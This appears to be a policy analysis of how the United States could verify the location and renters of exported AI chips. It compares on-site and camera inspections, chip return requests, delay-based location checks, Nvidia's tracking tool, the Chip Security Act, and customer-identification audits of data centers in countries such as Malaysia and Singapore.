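A team that checks 30 chips will probably notice if a tenth of the data center's chips are missing, but it will usually miss the loss of one in a hundred. These odds are about the same for any large data center. The calculation assumes that the inspectors have a reliable list of the chips that should be there, but most operators do not have to keep one. Even without a list, an inspector may notice that a building is far too small for the number of chips its owner has bought.

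Remote video replaces an auditor's visit with fixed cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors nuclear material with cameras in containers that reveal tampering, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. In a data center, each camera would carry a cryptographic certificate so that the auditor could tell which device the footage came from. Each camera would also be in view of another, which would record anyone who tampered with it.

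The main worry is a fake video feed, because AI can now generate convincing video in real time. The auditor can ask staff to do something unscripted, or add laser scanners that detect movement around the racks, so that anyone faking the feed has to fool several systems at once. Equipment is also a problem, because the IAEA's cameras are not on sale and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the most suitable commercial model they found stamps its footage with the time and place.

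In an auditor-directed walkthrough, the operator's staff carry a camera while the auditor tells them where to go, which racks to open and which serial numbers to show. The auditor may also have them hold up a code to prove that the video is live. The auditor then compares the video with the inventory and the export papers. This method suits sites where fixed cameras are impractical, or where another check has found something unusual.

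All three methods cover only the buildings that inspectors know about. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. A smuggler could follow the rules in one data center and run diverted chips in another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that infrared imaging from a distance can reveal undeclared data centers by their heat. Imaging does not require the host's consent, but it cannot show whose chips are inside.

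### Asking the owner to send a chip back

Random return requests would let US officials check chips without traveling to them. BIS would keep a registry of serial numbers and owners, pick some numbers at random, and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The owner would have to use an established courier, which makes it harder to send the chip from somewhere else. Staff there would check that it was the right chip and return it. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

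The two-day deadline makes the evidence good, because a smuggler who has sent 5,000 chips to China would have to find one particular chip there and get it back across the border in time. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a replica or a swapped label, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

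They also argue that the burden on owners would be small, because data centers already replace broken chips. At one US supercomputing center with 1,056 Nvidia chips, staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. That argument holds only if BIS asks for very few chips. An operator with 5,000 chips would normally replace about 22 a year, so a single request for 30 would more than double that work. But if BIS asked for only five, it would have a 41% chance of noticing that a tenth of the operator's chips were missing. The method could deter smuggling across a whole region, but clearing one suspected data center would take a much larger request.

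The host government has less to do here than in an inspection, since no US official enters the data center. It could still interfere unintentionally. Malaysia, for example, requires 30 days' notice for its export permit, so a Malaysian operator could send a chip to the US embassy in Kuala Lumpur in time, but not to the one in Singapore. The registry would also have gaps unless foreign resellers and their governments reported who had bought the chips secondhand.

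### Timing a chip's reply

Delay-based location uses the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. The system needs "landmark" servers, which are trusted computers at known locations. A check has three steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

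The signature proves which chip answered. Because the number is new each time, the operator cannot replay an old reply. The response time puts an upper limit on how far away the chip can be.

A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. It has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 km of distance:

*maximum distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds*

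The chip is usually much closer than this limit, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. Signing also takes time, and 5 milliseconds of it would add 500 km to the limit, so the chip has to sign quickly or the checker has to know how much time to subtract.

If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 km. A reply from Hainan, China's large southern island, would need about 20 milliseconds because the island is almost 2,000 km away, so the chip is not in mainland China. But it could be in Singapore, across the strait in the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, or on the Indonesian island of Batam, all within about 30 km of central Singapore. Better measurements would not help much. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid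 News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where a chip is than a fast one. A reply that takes 25 milliseconds might come from a chip in China, or from one in Singapore with a poor connection. An operator can also slow a chip's replies on purpose by sending them over a longer route.

Making a distant chip look close is harder. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could shorten the delay with private fiber lines and fast connections. This would fool a checker who estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds, but the signal still cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. A reply with a 2-millisecond round trip must therefore come from within 300 km. A more serious attack would be to take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements, or to copy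 a chip's secret key so that a device near the server could answer in its place.

The system would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware, the chips' basic software, and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Satellite positioning, which works for phones and laptops, does not suit AI chips, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. GeoComply sells location checks, so it has a commercial interest in the idea, but others have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100.

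### Which legal questions a time limit can answer

For a data center in Malaysia or the UAE, a rough distance estimate is enough to show that the chips have not gone to China. The method is weaker near China's border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a 2-millisecond reply to a server there would not show which country the chip is in. More landmark servers along the border could narrow down the chip's location.

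Many other violations involve little or no movement. Moving advanced chips from Singapore to Johor usually requires a US license, but the two places are too close together to be distinguished using a landmark server. A server inside the data center could locate the chips more precisely, but the operator would have physical control of it and could tamper with it. Even a perfectly accurate location check would not detect a sale that leaves the chips in the same rack, or a rental to a company in China.

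Timing checks also work only when a chip is running and connected to a network. They cannot locate chips in a crate or a warehouse, so BIS would not know that a shipment had been diverted until the chips failed to appear at the data center.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that operators can use it to see their chips worldwide, monitor their condition and check their integrity cryptographically. The tool is free and open source. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it estimates location from server data and communication delays.

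On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool lets these customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, only about half as many as Megaspeed could have bought with the $7.5 billion in the allegation against it.

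Voltgrid News points out that the announcement did not include a start date, a list of chips or a penalty for operators that refuse. Attestation reportedly works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. If so, the tool cannot securely identify the older H100s that are already in many data centers. It is also unclear whether BIS would see the data outside an audit, as US partners are supposed to with G42's planned system.

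Nvidia can impose such a condition in every country at once, without waiting for host governments to pass laws. But Nvidia makes money from the customers it would be monitoring. The announcement also came three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to a Senate committee about chips reaching China.

Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the Fleet Intelligence tool if it helped customers get licenses faster. He also complained that honest Malaysian customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance.

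### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved its version in March 2026. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott backed adding the act to the annual defense bill. He was the last lawmaker who needed to approve the addition, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the act was in the House's final version of the defense bill by December 9, but Congress had not yet passed the bill.

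The original bill would have required location verification within 180 days. The version that Representative Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the defense bill in June is looser. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data center chips that a company exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. Commerce could choose among these mechanisms and vary them by region and company:

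- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- delay-based location checks through a trusted landmark server
- any other method that gives Commerce significant confidence that the chips have not gone to a forbidden country

An American cloud company in Malaysia might therefore only have to certify its own records, while a Malaysian competitor would have to connect its chips to a landmark server. The requirement applies when chips move or change hands, so it might not cover chips already installed abroad.

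The June text would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. The record would give inspectors the list they need, and BIS could use it for return requests. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they hurt American companies' ability to compete with foreign chip makers.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes the committee's version because it requires only "periodic" audits, which an operator could prepare for. Surprise does matter, but Commerce could still require unannounced audits in its regulations. Rehman also objects that Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and two more to require them, so improvements might not arrive until about four years after the act passed.

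Host governments could benefit from the act, which would require Commerce to report within 210 days on whether it could relax export controls for countries where chips carry these mechanisms. But the act does not guarantee any country more chips, and Commerce could decide that no relaxation is justified.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need about ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. These employees would write rules, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate does not mention inspectors abroad, which suggests that companies would do most of the checking.

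### Objections to location checks

Nvidia's industry association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said Nvidia's own staff had told him in technical talks that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes the objection hard to defend for its newest chips, although nobody has tested the method on a large scale against determined smugglers.

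A more important objection is that the checks could make the chips less secure. Nvidia's public position has been "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip of the 1990s designed to let the authorities read private messages. A location check only requires the AI chip to sign a random number, which reveals nothing about a customer's data. But it still adds software to every chip, which an attacker could try to exploit.

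Supporters reply that the act rules out the most feared outcomes. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the act "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. That overstates the June text. Under that text, nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a mechanism that disables a chip outside a set area, or a physical change to the chip, and Commerce's other powers stay as they are. This would only partly reassure a foreign buyer worried that Washington might one day switch off its data center.

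Critics also argue that smugglers could fake a location. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that a large smuggling project would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. Ansari similarly thinks the aim should be to make tampering evident, as in nuclear inspections, since making it impossible is unrealistic. This is a reasonable standard for export controls, because BIS does not need to catch every chip if it can make a data center's worth of stolen chips hard to hide.

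China objects to the idea. Its state broadcaster warned that the act threatened global supply chains and reported that some US exports already contained tracking mechanisms (CGTN's *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* (2025)). China has an obvious interest in discouraging a measure against smuggling into China, but the warning could still influence other buyers. If chips must send a signal to an American company's servers, a government that already doubts American suppliers may see that as a reason to try Huawei's chips.

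Host governments seem to have said little in public about location checks. They could reasonably object that the signals would let whoever runs the landmark servers count the advanced chips running in their country, including those in military or intelligence data centers. Under the June text, Commerce must work out how the rules would apply in countries with data privacy laws or laws that keep data within their borders.

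The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that companies, not the US government, would have to prove where their chips are, and that audits could replace location signals at sites with no outside connection. Host governments would then face an awkward choice between connecting their most sensitive data centers to outside networks and letting auditors into them.

### When a chip does not answer

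Delay-based checks do the most to reduce the need for the host government's consent. BIS could learn every day that tens of thousands of chips in Malaysia were still far from China, without asking the Malaysian government for anything. Return requests also reduce the need for consent, provided that the host lets operators comply. Video inspections mostly change what the host has to agree to, from admitting American inspectors to letting footage and inventory records leave the country. A law like China's Data Security Law could block those transfers as easily as a ministry can refuse a visit.

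Even the best remote check can show only that something may be wrong. Chips stop responding when they are stolen, but also when they fail, lose power or lose their network connection. In a data center with 5,000 chips, it would be normal for two to stop responding in a month. Losing contact with 500 in one night would be abnormal, but the cause could still be innocent, such as a fire or a cut cable.

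BIS could respond to a failed location check without the host's help by asking the operator for an explanation and holding back its next shipment. This puts pressure on operators to cooperate, but a dishonest one may instead invent a more convincing story. To find out what happened, investigators would have to enter the data center, question the staff and trace the trucks that left, and only the host's police and customs officers can compel people to answer.

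Remote checks could make that request easier to grant. In Malaysia, BIS could ask to visit only the two data centers with unexplained gaps, rather than all 55. A refusal would also look worse, because the host would be turning down a specific inquiry into missing chips. But the host would have to let inspectors in within days, much sooner than the 60 days that BIS's 2022 policy allows.

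## Proposals for checking who rents the chips and what for

A company in Shenzhen could rent 400 of Nvidia's B200 chips in a Johor data center and use them over a network, and daily location checks would confirm only that the chips are in Johor. Since November 2026, such a rental can require a US license. To enforce the rule, BIS has to know who the data center's customers are, who owns those customers and how much computing power they get. Avellar and Grunewald propose four methods of checking, all of which depend on business records that are mostly outside the United States.

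### Four ways to check a customer

| Method | Main records | Who holds them | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced KYC | Ownership structure, directors, intended use, facility addresses | The customer and company registers | Medium | Not invasive |
| KYC audit | The seller's files on its customers, licenses, shipping records | The seller and BIS | Medium | Not invasive |
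| Line-of-business check | The customer's declaration, registry filings, financial statements | The customer and company registers | Low | Not invasive |
| Capacity audit | Chip allocation logs, bills, usage data | The cloud provider | Medium | Relatively invasive |

A "medium" rating means that a sophisticated evader could get around the check, and "low" means that someone with moderate resources could get around it alone. The ratings are the authors' judgments, not test results. Avellar and Grunewald wrote before the November rule and designed the KYC checks for companies that sell chips, but a data center could run the same checks on its renters.

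**Enhanced KYC.** Exporters already collect a buyer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements. For orders with warning signs, such as a purchase that does not fit the buyer's business, Avellar and Grunewald would add three steps:

1. The seller collects the buyer's full ownership structure, up through its parent companies to the people who own them, along with the names of its directors and the intended use of the chips.
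2. It screens those names against US sanctions and export control lists, using commercial software that searches corporate filings for hidden links.
3. It certifies the results to BIS on an online platform, which BIS would have to build.

Much of this information comes from the customer. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that end-use certificates are "self-representations", which someone planning to evade the rules will not fill in truthfully. The software helps only if its data include the relevant companies. Screening names is also not enough for the November rule, because a Chinese company can need a license without being on any list. Holland & Knight (2026) advises exporters and resellers to also check where a customer and its parent are headquartered. Even a thorough check can go out of date, since a customer may change owners a month later.

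In a KYC audit, an auditor checks whether the seller did its KYC properly and whether it avoided learning inconvenient facts, for instance by discouraging customers from discussing their plans. The seller uploads a report on every customer that buys more than a set number of chips in a year. The BIS platform compares these reports with licenses and shipping records to find customers missing from the reports, and BIS officers review the riskiest cases.

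That comparison would not work for rentals, because no chips are shipped to the customer. If a seller leaves out a customer who received 500 chips, BIS can find the shipment in its own files, but it would have no such record of a renter that a data center left out.

In a **line-of-business check**, the customer declares its business and what it will run on the chips, and an auditor with local expertise compares the declaration with public records. A small biology laboratory that wants a huge amount of computing power would stand out. Avellar and Grunewald consider the method best for countries with a low risk of diversion, because a front company can pick a business that explains heavy use. The November rule's exemption for recommender systems creates a similar problem, because a Chinese online shop would pass easily whatever else it ran on the chips.

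**Capacity audits.** The cloud provider compiles logs of the chips it assigned to each customer, its bills and any data on usage or electricity. It then calculates each customer's total computation, a method that Avellar and Grunewald take from Heim and colleagues' *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024):

*computation = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds in use × number of chips*

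The provider checks the totals against the hours it billed and reports them twice a year to BIS or an auditor.

Suppose one customer rents 400 B200s for 90 days and runs them at 40% of their peak speed of 4,500 trillion operations per second. Its total is about 5.6 × 10^24 operations. A customer that rents 200 B200s for 180 days and runs them at the same speed reaches the same total. But the first customer has 14.4 million TPP and the second has 7.2 million, so only the first exceeds the November rule's threshold of 12 million. Their bills might look the same, because each used 864,000 chip-hours. An auditor would need the allocation logs to see how many chips each could use at once.

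The auditor would also need to know who owns the customers. The threshold applies to the total a data center provides to all Chinese companies, so two customers with 200 B200s each would exceed it together if both had Chinese parent companies. An auditor who checked capacity but treated them as unrelated local companies would miss this.

A renter can also divide its work among several providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. Competitors might be reluctant to share this information, and companies in different countries would need laws that allow it.

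### A Chinese renter behind a reseller

In another invented example, a Shenzhen AI company's Singapore subsidiary rents 400 B200s from a Malaysian reseller, which rents them from a Malaysian-owned data center in Johor. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers computing power provided "to or for" Chinese companies, so it still applies to a deal made through a reseller.

| Link | Document that would reveal it | Government that could compel it |
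|---|---|---|
| A US server maker sold the chips to the data center | Invoice and shipping filing | United States |
| The data center rents them to the reseller | Rental contract and allocation logs | Malaysia |
| The reseller rents them to the subsidiary | Second rental contract and payment records | Malaysia, or Singapore for the subsidiary's copies |
| The Shenzhen company owns the subsidiary | Company register and shareholder records | Singapore |
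| The parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen | Chinese business registration | China, though the information may be public |

The United States can compel only the sales records, which show nothing unusual. The other governments could obtain their documents only if local law gave them grounds to ask. Malaysia, for instance, does not require data centers to disclose their end users.

An ordinary KYC check by the data center would also find nothing, because its direct customer is a Malaysian company with Malaysian owners. To find the Singapore subsidiary, the data center would have to ask the reseller who its customers are and get an honest answer. Many logins from Shenzhen in the data center's network logs might be a clue, but the renter could route its connection through Singapore.

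Singapore could probably identify the parent quickly once it knew the subsidiary's name. If a local resident held the shares for the parent, bank records might show who provided the money. But Singapore would have no reason to look until someone in Malaysia found the second rental contract. An investigation therefore has to start at the data center and pass from Malaysia to Singapore.

Buying the chips would have been riskier for the subsidiary than renting them, because the purchase would have required a license, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. The supplier would have had to ask about the subsidiary's parent company, whereas in the rental the supplier's buyer is a Malaysian data center.

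### Private auditors with BIS accreditation

BIS has too few officers to read the contracts of every large data center. Aarne and Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (2026), propose that importers of certain goods hire private auditors. BIS would accredit the auditors and approve their plans, and the auditors would report signs of a violation to BIS. Accounting firms, inspection companies and manufacturers could compete for the work. BIS could require an audit as a license condition, or it could waive the license requirement for buyers who hire an auditor.

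Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. They call that an upper bound, but it works out to about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a visit that may involve foreign travel. The estimate is also for finding diverted chips, and tracing the owners of a data center's customers would take longer. But even at ten times the estimate, audits would cost only 0.05% of the purchase price, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

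BIS would need about three people for two to five months to start the program and six to 14 people to run it, though Aarne and Grunewald say these figures are very uncertain. BIS would need far more people to do the inspections itself.

The importer chooses and pays the auditor, which weakens the proposal. An importer with something to hide would prefer an auditor that finds little, and an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to oblige. BIS could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself or by repeating some audits and comparing the results.

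BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a laboratory to test certain AI chips before a company ships them to China. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, and it must not be under Chinese control or have a financial interest in any party to the sale. Similar rules for auditors would protect against obvious conflicts of interest, but a host government may be less willing to accept auditors if they all have to be American.

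Under the proposal, BIS could penalize an auditor for failing to carry out its approved plan. It is harder to decide what should happen when an auditor follows the plan and still misses a violation. An auditor that faced no penalty might do only the minimum, but if auditors were liable for everything they missed, few would accept work in risky countries, or they would charge much more. A reasonable middle course would be to penalize auditors that ignore warning signs, much as the EAR treat an exporter that avoids learning the truth.

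Aarne and Grunewald's summary does not address whether a host government would have to license the auditors. A private firm can enter a data center at the operator's invitation, so it may not need special permission from the host government. But the host could require foreign auditors to get a local license, or stop them from sending records abroad. China showed in August 2026 that it was willing to penalize a private testing company for helping a US regulator.

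Private auditors also cannot compel anyone outside the company that hired them to cooperate. In the Johor example, an auditor could read the data center's contract with the reseller but could not demand the reseller's contract with the subsidiary. The data center could partly solve this problem by making resellers agree to audits before it rents them chips. BIS could make this requirement a condition of the data center's license.

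### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

The US government has tried before to make cloud companies identify their customers. In January 2021 President Trump ordered Commerce to propose identity checks that would stop foreign hackers from using American cloud services anonymously. President Biden later ordered it to propose that cloud companies also report foreign customers training large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined both requirements in a proposed rule.

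Under the BIS proposal, American cloud companies would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses. They would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and of the people who owned or controlled them, and decide what to do if they could not. BIS did not propose collecting national identification numbers because it considered that too burdensome. It asked for comments on whether to require independent audits.

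The proposal would have covered resellers, which ordinary KYC can miss, by requiring American cloud companies to ensure that their foreign resellers identified their own customers. This duty would not have applied in the Johor example, because the data center is Malaysian. If it had, the reseller would have had to verify the Singapore subsidiary and its owners. BIS also excluded foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies.

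The ownership test also does not quite fit the November rule. BIS wanted to identify people who own at least 25% of a customer or exercise substantial control over it. A large Chinese company may have many small shareholders and no person who owns 25%. The cloud company might then record a manager's name but not that the ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. A new version could fix this by having cloud companies record where the parent is headquartered.

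Comments on the proposal were due by April 29, 2024. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology policy think tank, supported the aim but argued that the measures would be ineffective, put customers' privacy at risk and make American providers less competitive. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, which had supported the rule. In 2026, after the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology still called for a know-your-customer (KYC) system for cloud companies.

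The government could revive part of the proposal. It rested on a national emergency over cyberattacks, which the president extended in March 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026). The Remote Access Security Act offers another route. If BIS used the bill's powers, cloud companies would have to verify that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or had a license, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). BIS could penalize companies abroad as well as in the United States.

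The bill would also cover data centers in the United States. Carnegie warns that if the government restricted only foreign rentals, Chinese companies might rent directly from US-based data centers. But the change could be difficult for cloud companies. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that these companies built their compliance systems on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export.

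### Objections to checking customers

**Privacy.** Identity checks on every cloud customer would collect a lot of information about people of no interest to BIS. Heim and colleagues argue that providers should instead thoroughly investigate the customers relevant to advanced AI, who are few and mostly large companies. The November rule's threshold of 333 B200s is far above what a student or small business would normally rent. A provider would still need some basic information about smaller customers to notice if several belonged to the same Chinese parent.

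**Data protection law.** Company records contain personal data, such as directors' names and staff internet addresses. When Commerce first asked for comments on identity checks, in 2021, some commenters wanted any rule to be consistent with the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. Commerce replied in the 2024 proposal that the information it wanted was either not protected or exempt. That may be right for much of it, but European regulators and courts would decide. Under the GDPR, a foreign agency's order to hand over personal data is generally enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. An agreement with the host government would therefore give an operator a stronger legal basis for sharing the data than a demand from BIS alone.

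Some customers choose a cloud provider partly because it keeps their business confidential, as a bank would. Banks must still identify their customers and report suspicious activity to the authorities. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes adapting that system to AI. Providers above a certain size would verify who owns their customers and keep records, but they would report only cases that matched a high-risk profile set by the government, so most customer files would stay with the provider. A provider could, however, misjudge a customer or choose not to report one that pays well.

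**Commercial confidentiality.** Allocation logs can reveal when a company is training a new model and how large the project is. A cloud provider's customer list is also valuable to its competitors. BIS already requires sensitive customer information in one case, when exporters want to sell certain chips to China. They must list remote users who are located, or whose parent companies are located, in China or seven other countries and territories. An audit of a foreign data center could disclose less. The auditor could read the logs on site and tell BIS only how much computing power went to Chinese-owned customers, adding names if the total exceeded the threshold. BIS would then have to trust the auditor's ownership research, so it might want to recheck a few customers itself.

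An auditor could use power logs to guess what a customer does with rented chips. A log showing that 400 chips ran near full power for six weeks suggests that the customer was training a model, because chips that answer users' requests tend to be busier when those users are awake. But training a recommender system might use electricity in much the same way as training a language model, so the auditor could not determine from the logs alone whether the customer qualified for the November rule's exemption. Inspecting the customer's software or data would provide better evidence, but it would be much more intrusive, and confidential computing could prevent the provider from seeing either.

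Avellar and Grunewald add that some dangerous work, such as weapons research, may not need unusually large amounts of computing power. Capacity audits are therefore better at finding large AI projects than at finding every forbidden use. They suit the November rule's numerical threshold reasonably well, because an auditor can apply the threshold without knowing what the customer was doing, unless the customer claims the exemption.

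### Who should carry out the audits

The United States could audit data centers itself or through firms it accredits. The host's regulator could instead do the audits and report to BIS, or both governments could recognize the same independent auditor.

| | United States audits | Host's regulator audits | Jointly recognized auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the data center | Depends on the operator's consent and the host's tolerance | By law, if the host has passed one | By contract, with the host's approval |
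| Records held by resellers and banks | Hard to obtain | The regulator or police can demand them, if the law allows | The host has to obtain them |
| Main temptation | To look for violations that serve other US interests | To overlook valuable customers | To please whoever pays |
| Who can block the results | The host, by restricting data transfers | The host | Neither government alone, if both receive the same report |

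The US could most easily start audits at data centers that American companies own, because BIS can demand records from the parent company. At other data centers, BIS could make audits a condition of future chip licenses. The Data Center Validated End User program already combines US reviews with a promise from the host government that the technology will be "safe and secure", as Export Compliance Daily reported. That promise would be more useful for audits if the host government also agreed to let operators give their customer records to auditors.

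A host regulator could look beyond a single data center, following a reseller's payments and demanding the names of its customers. But BIS would depend on what the regulator chose to report. A host that earns a lot from Chinese renters might classify a doubtful customer as local, and it might fear that reporting a violation would bring US penalties for tolerating evasion. BIS could ask to repeat a random sample of the host's audits, but the host would have to agree.

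A jointly recognized auditor would give both governments the same evidence, so neither could easily hide an inconvenient finding. The host could limit what information leaves the country, and BIS could insist on rules to keep the auditor independent. This would take longer to negotiate, because the governments would have to agree on who may be an auditor, who pays and what happens when they disagree about who owns a customer. It seems to best suit a large data center when the host does not want US officials in the building and BIS does not fully trust the data center's own reports.

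Even a good agreement between the United States and Malaysia would not be enough in the Johor example. The auditor might find the rental contract with the Singapore subsidiary, but Singapore would still hold the bank records that might show who was behind the subsidiary. Singapore's planned mechanism for sharing information with Washington could help if it covered such cases. Otherwise, the auditor would have the renter's name but could not tell whether the rental needed a license.
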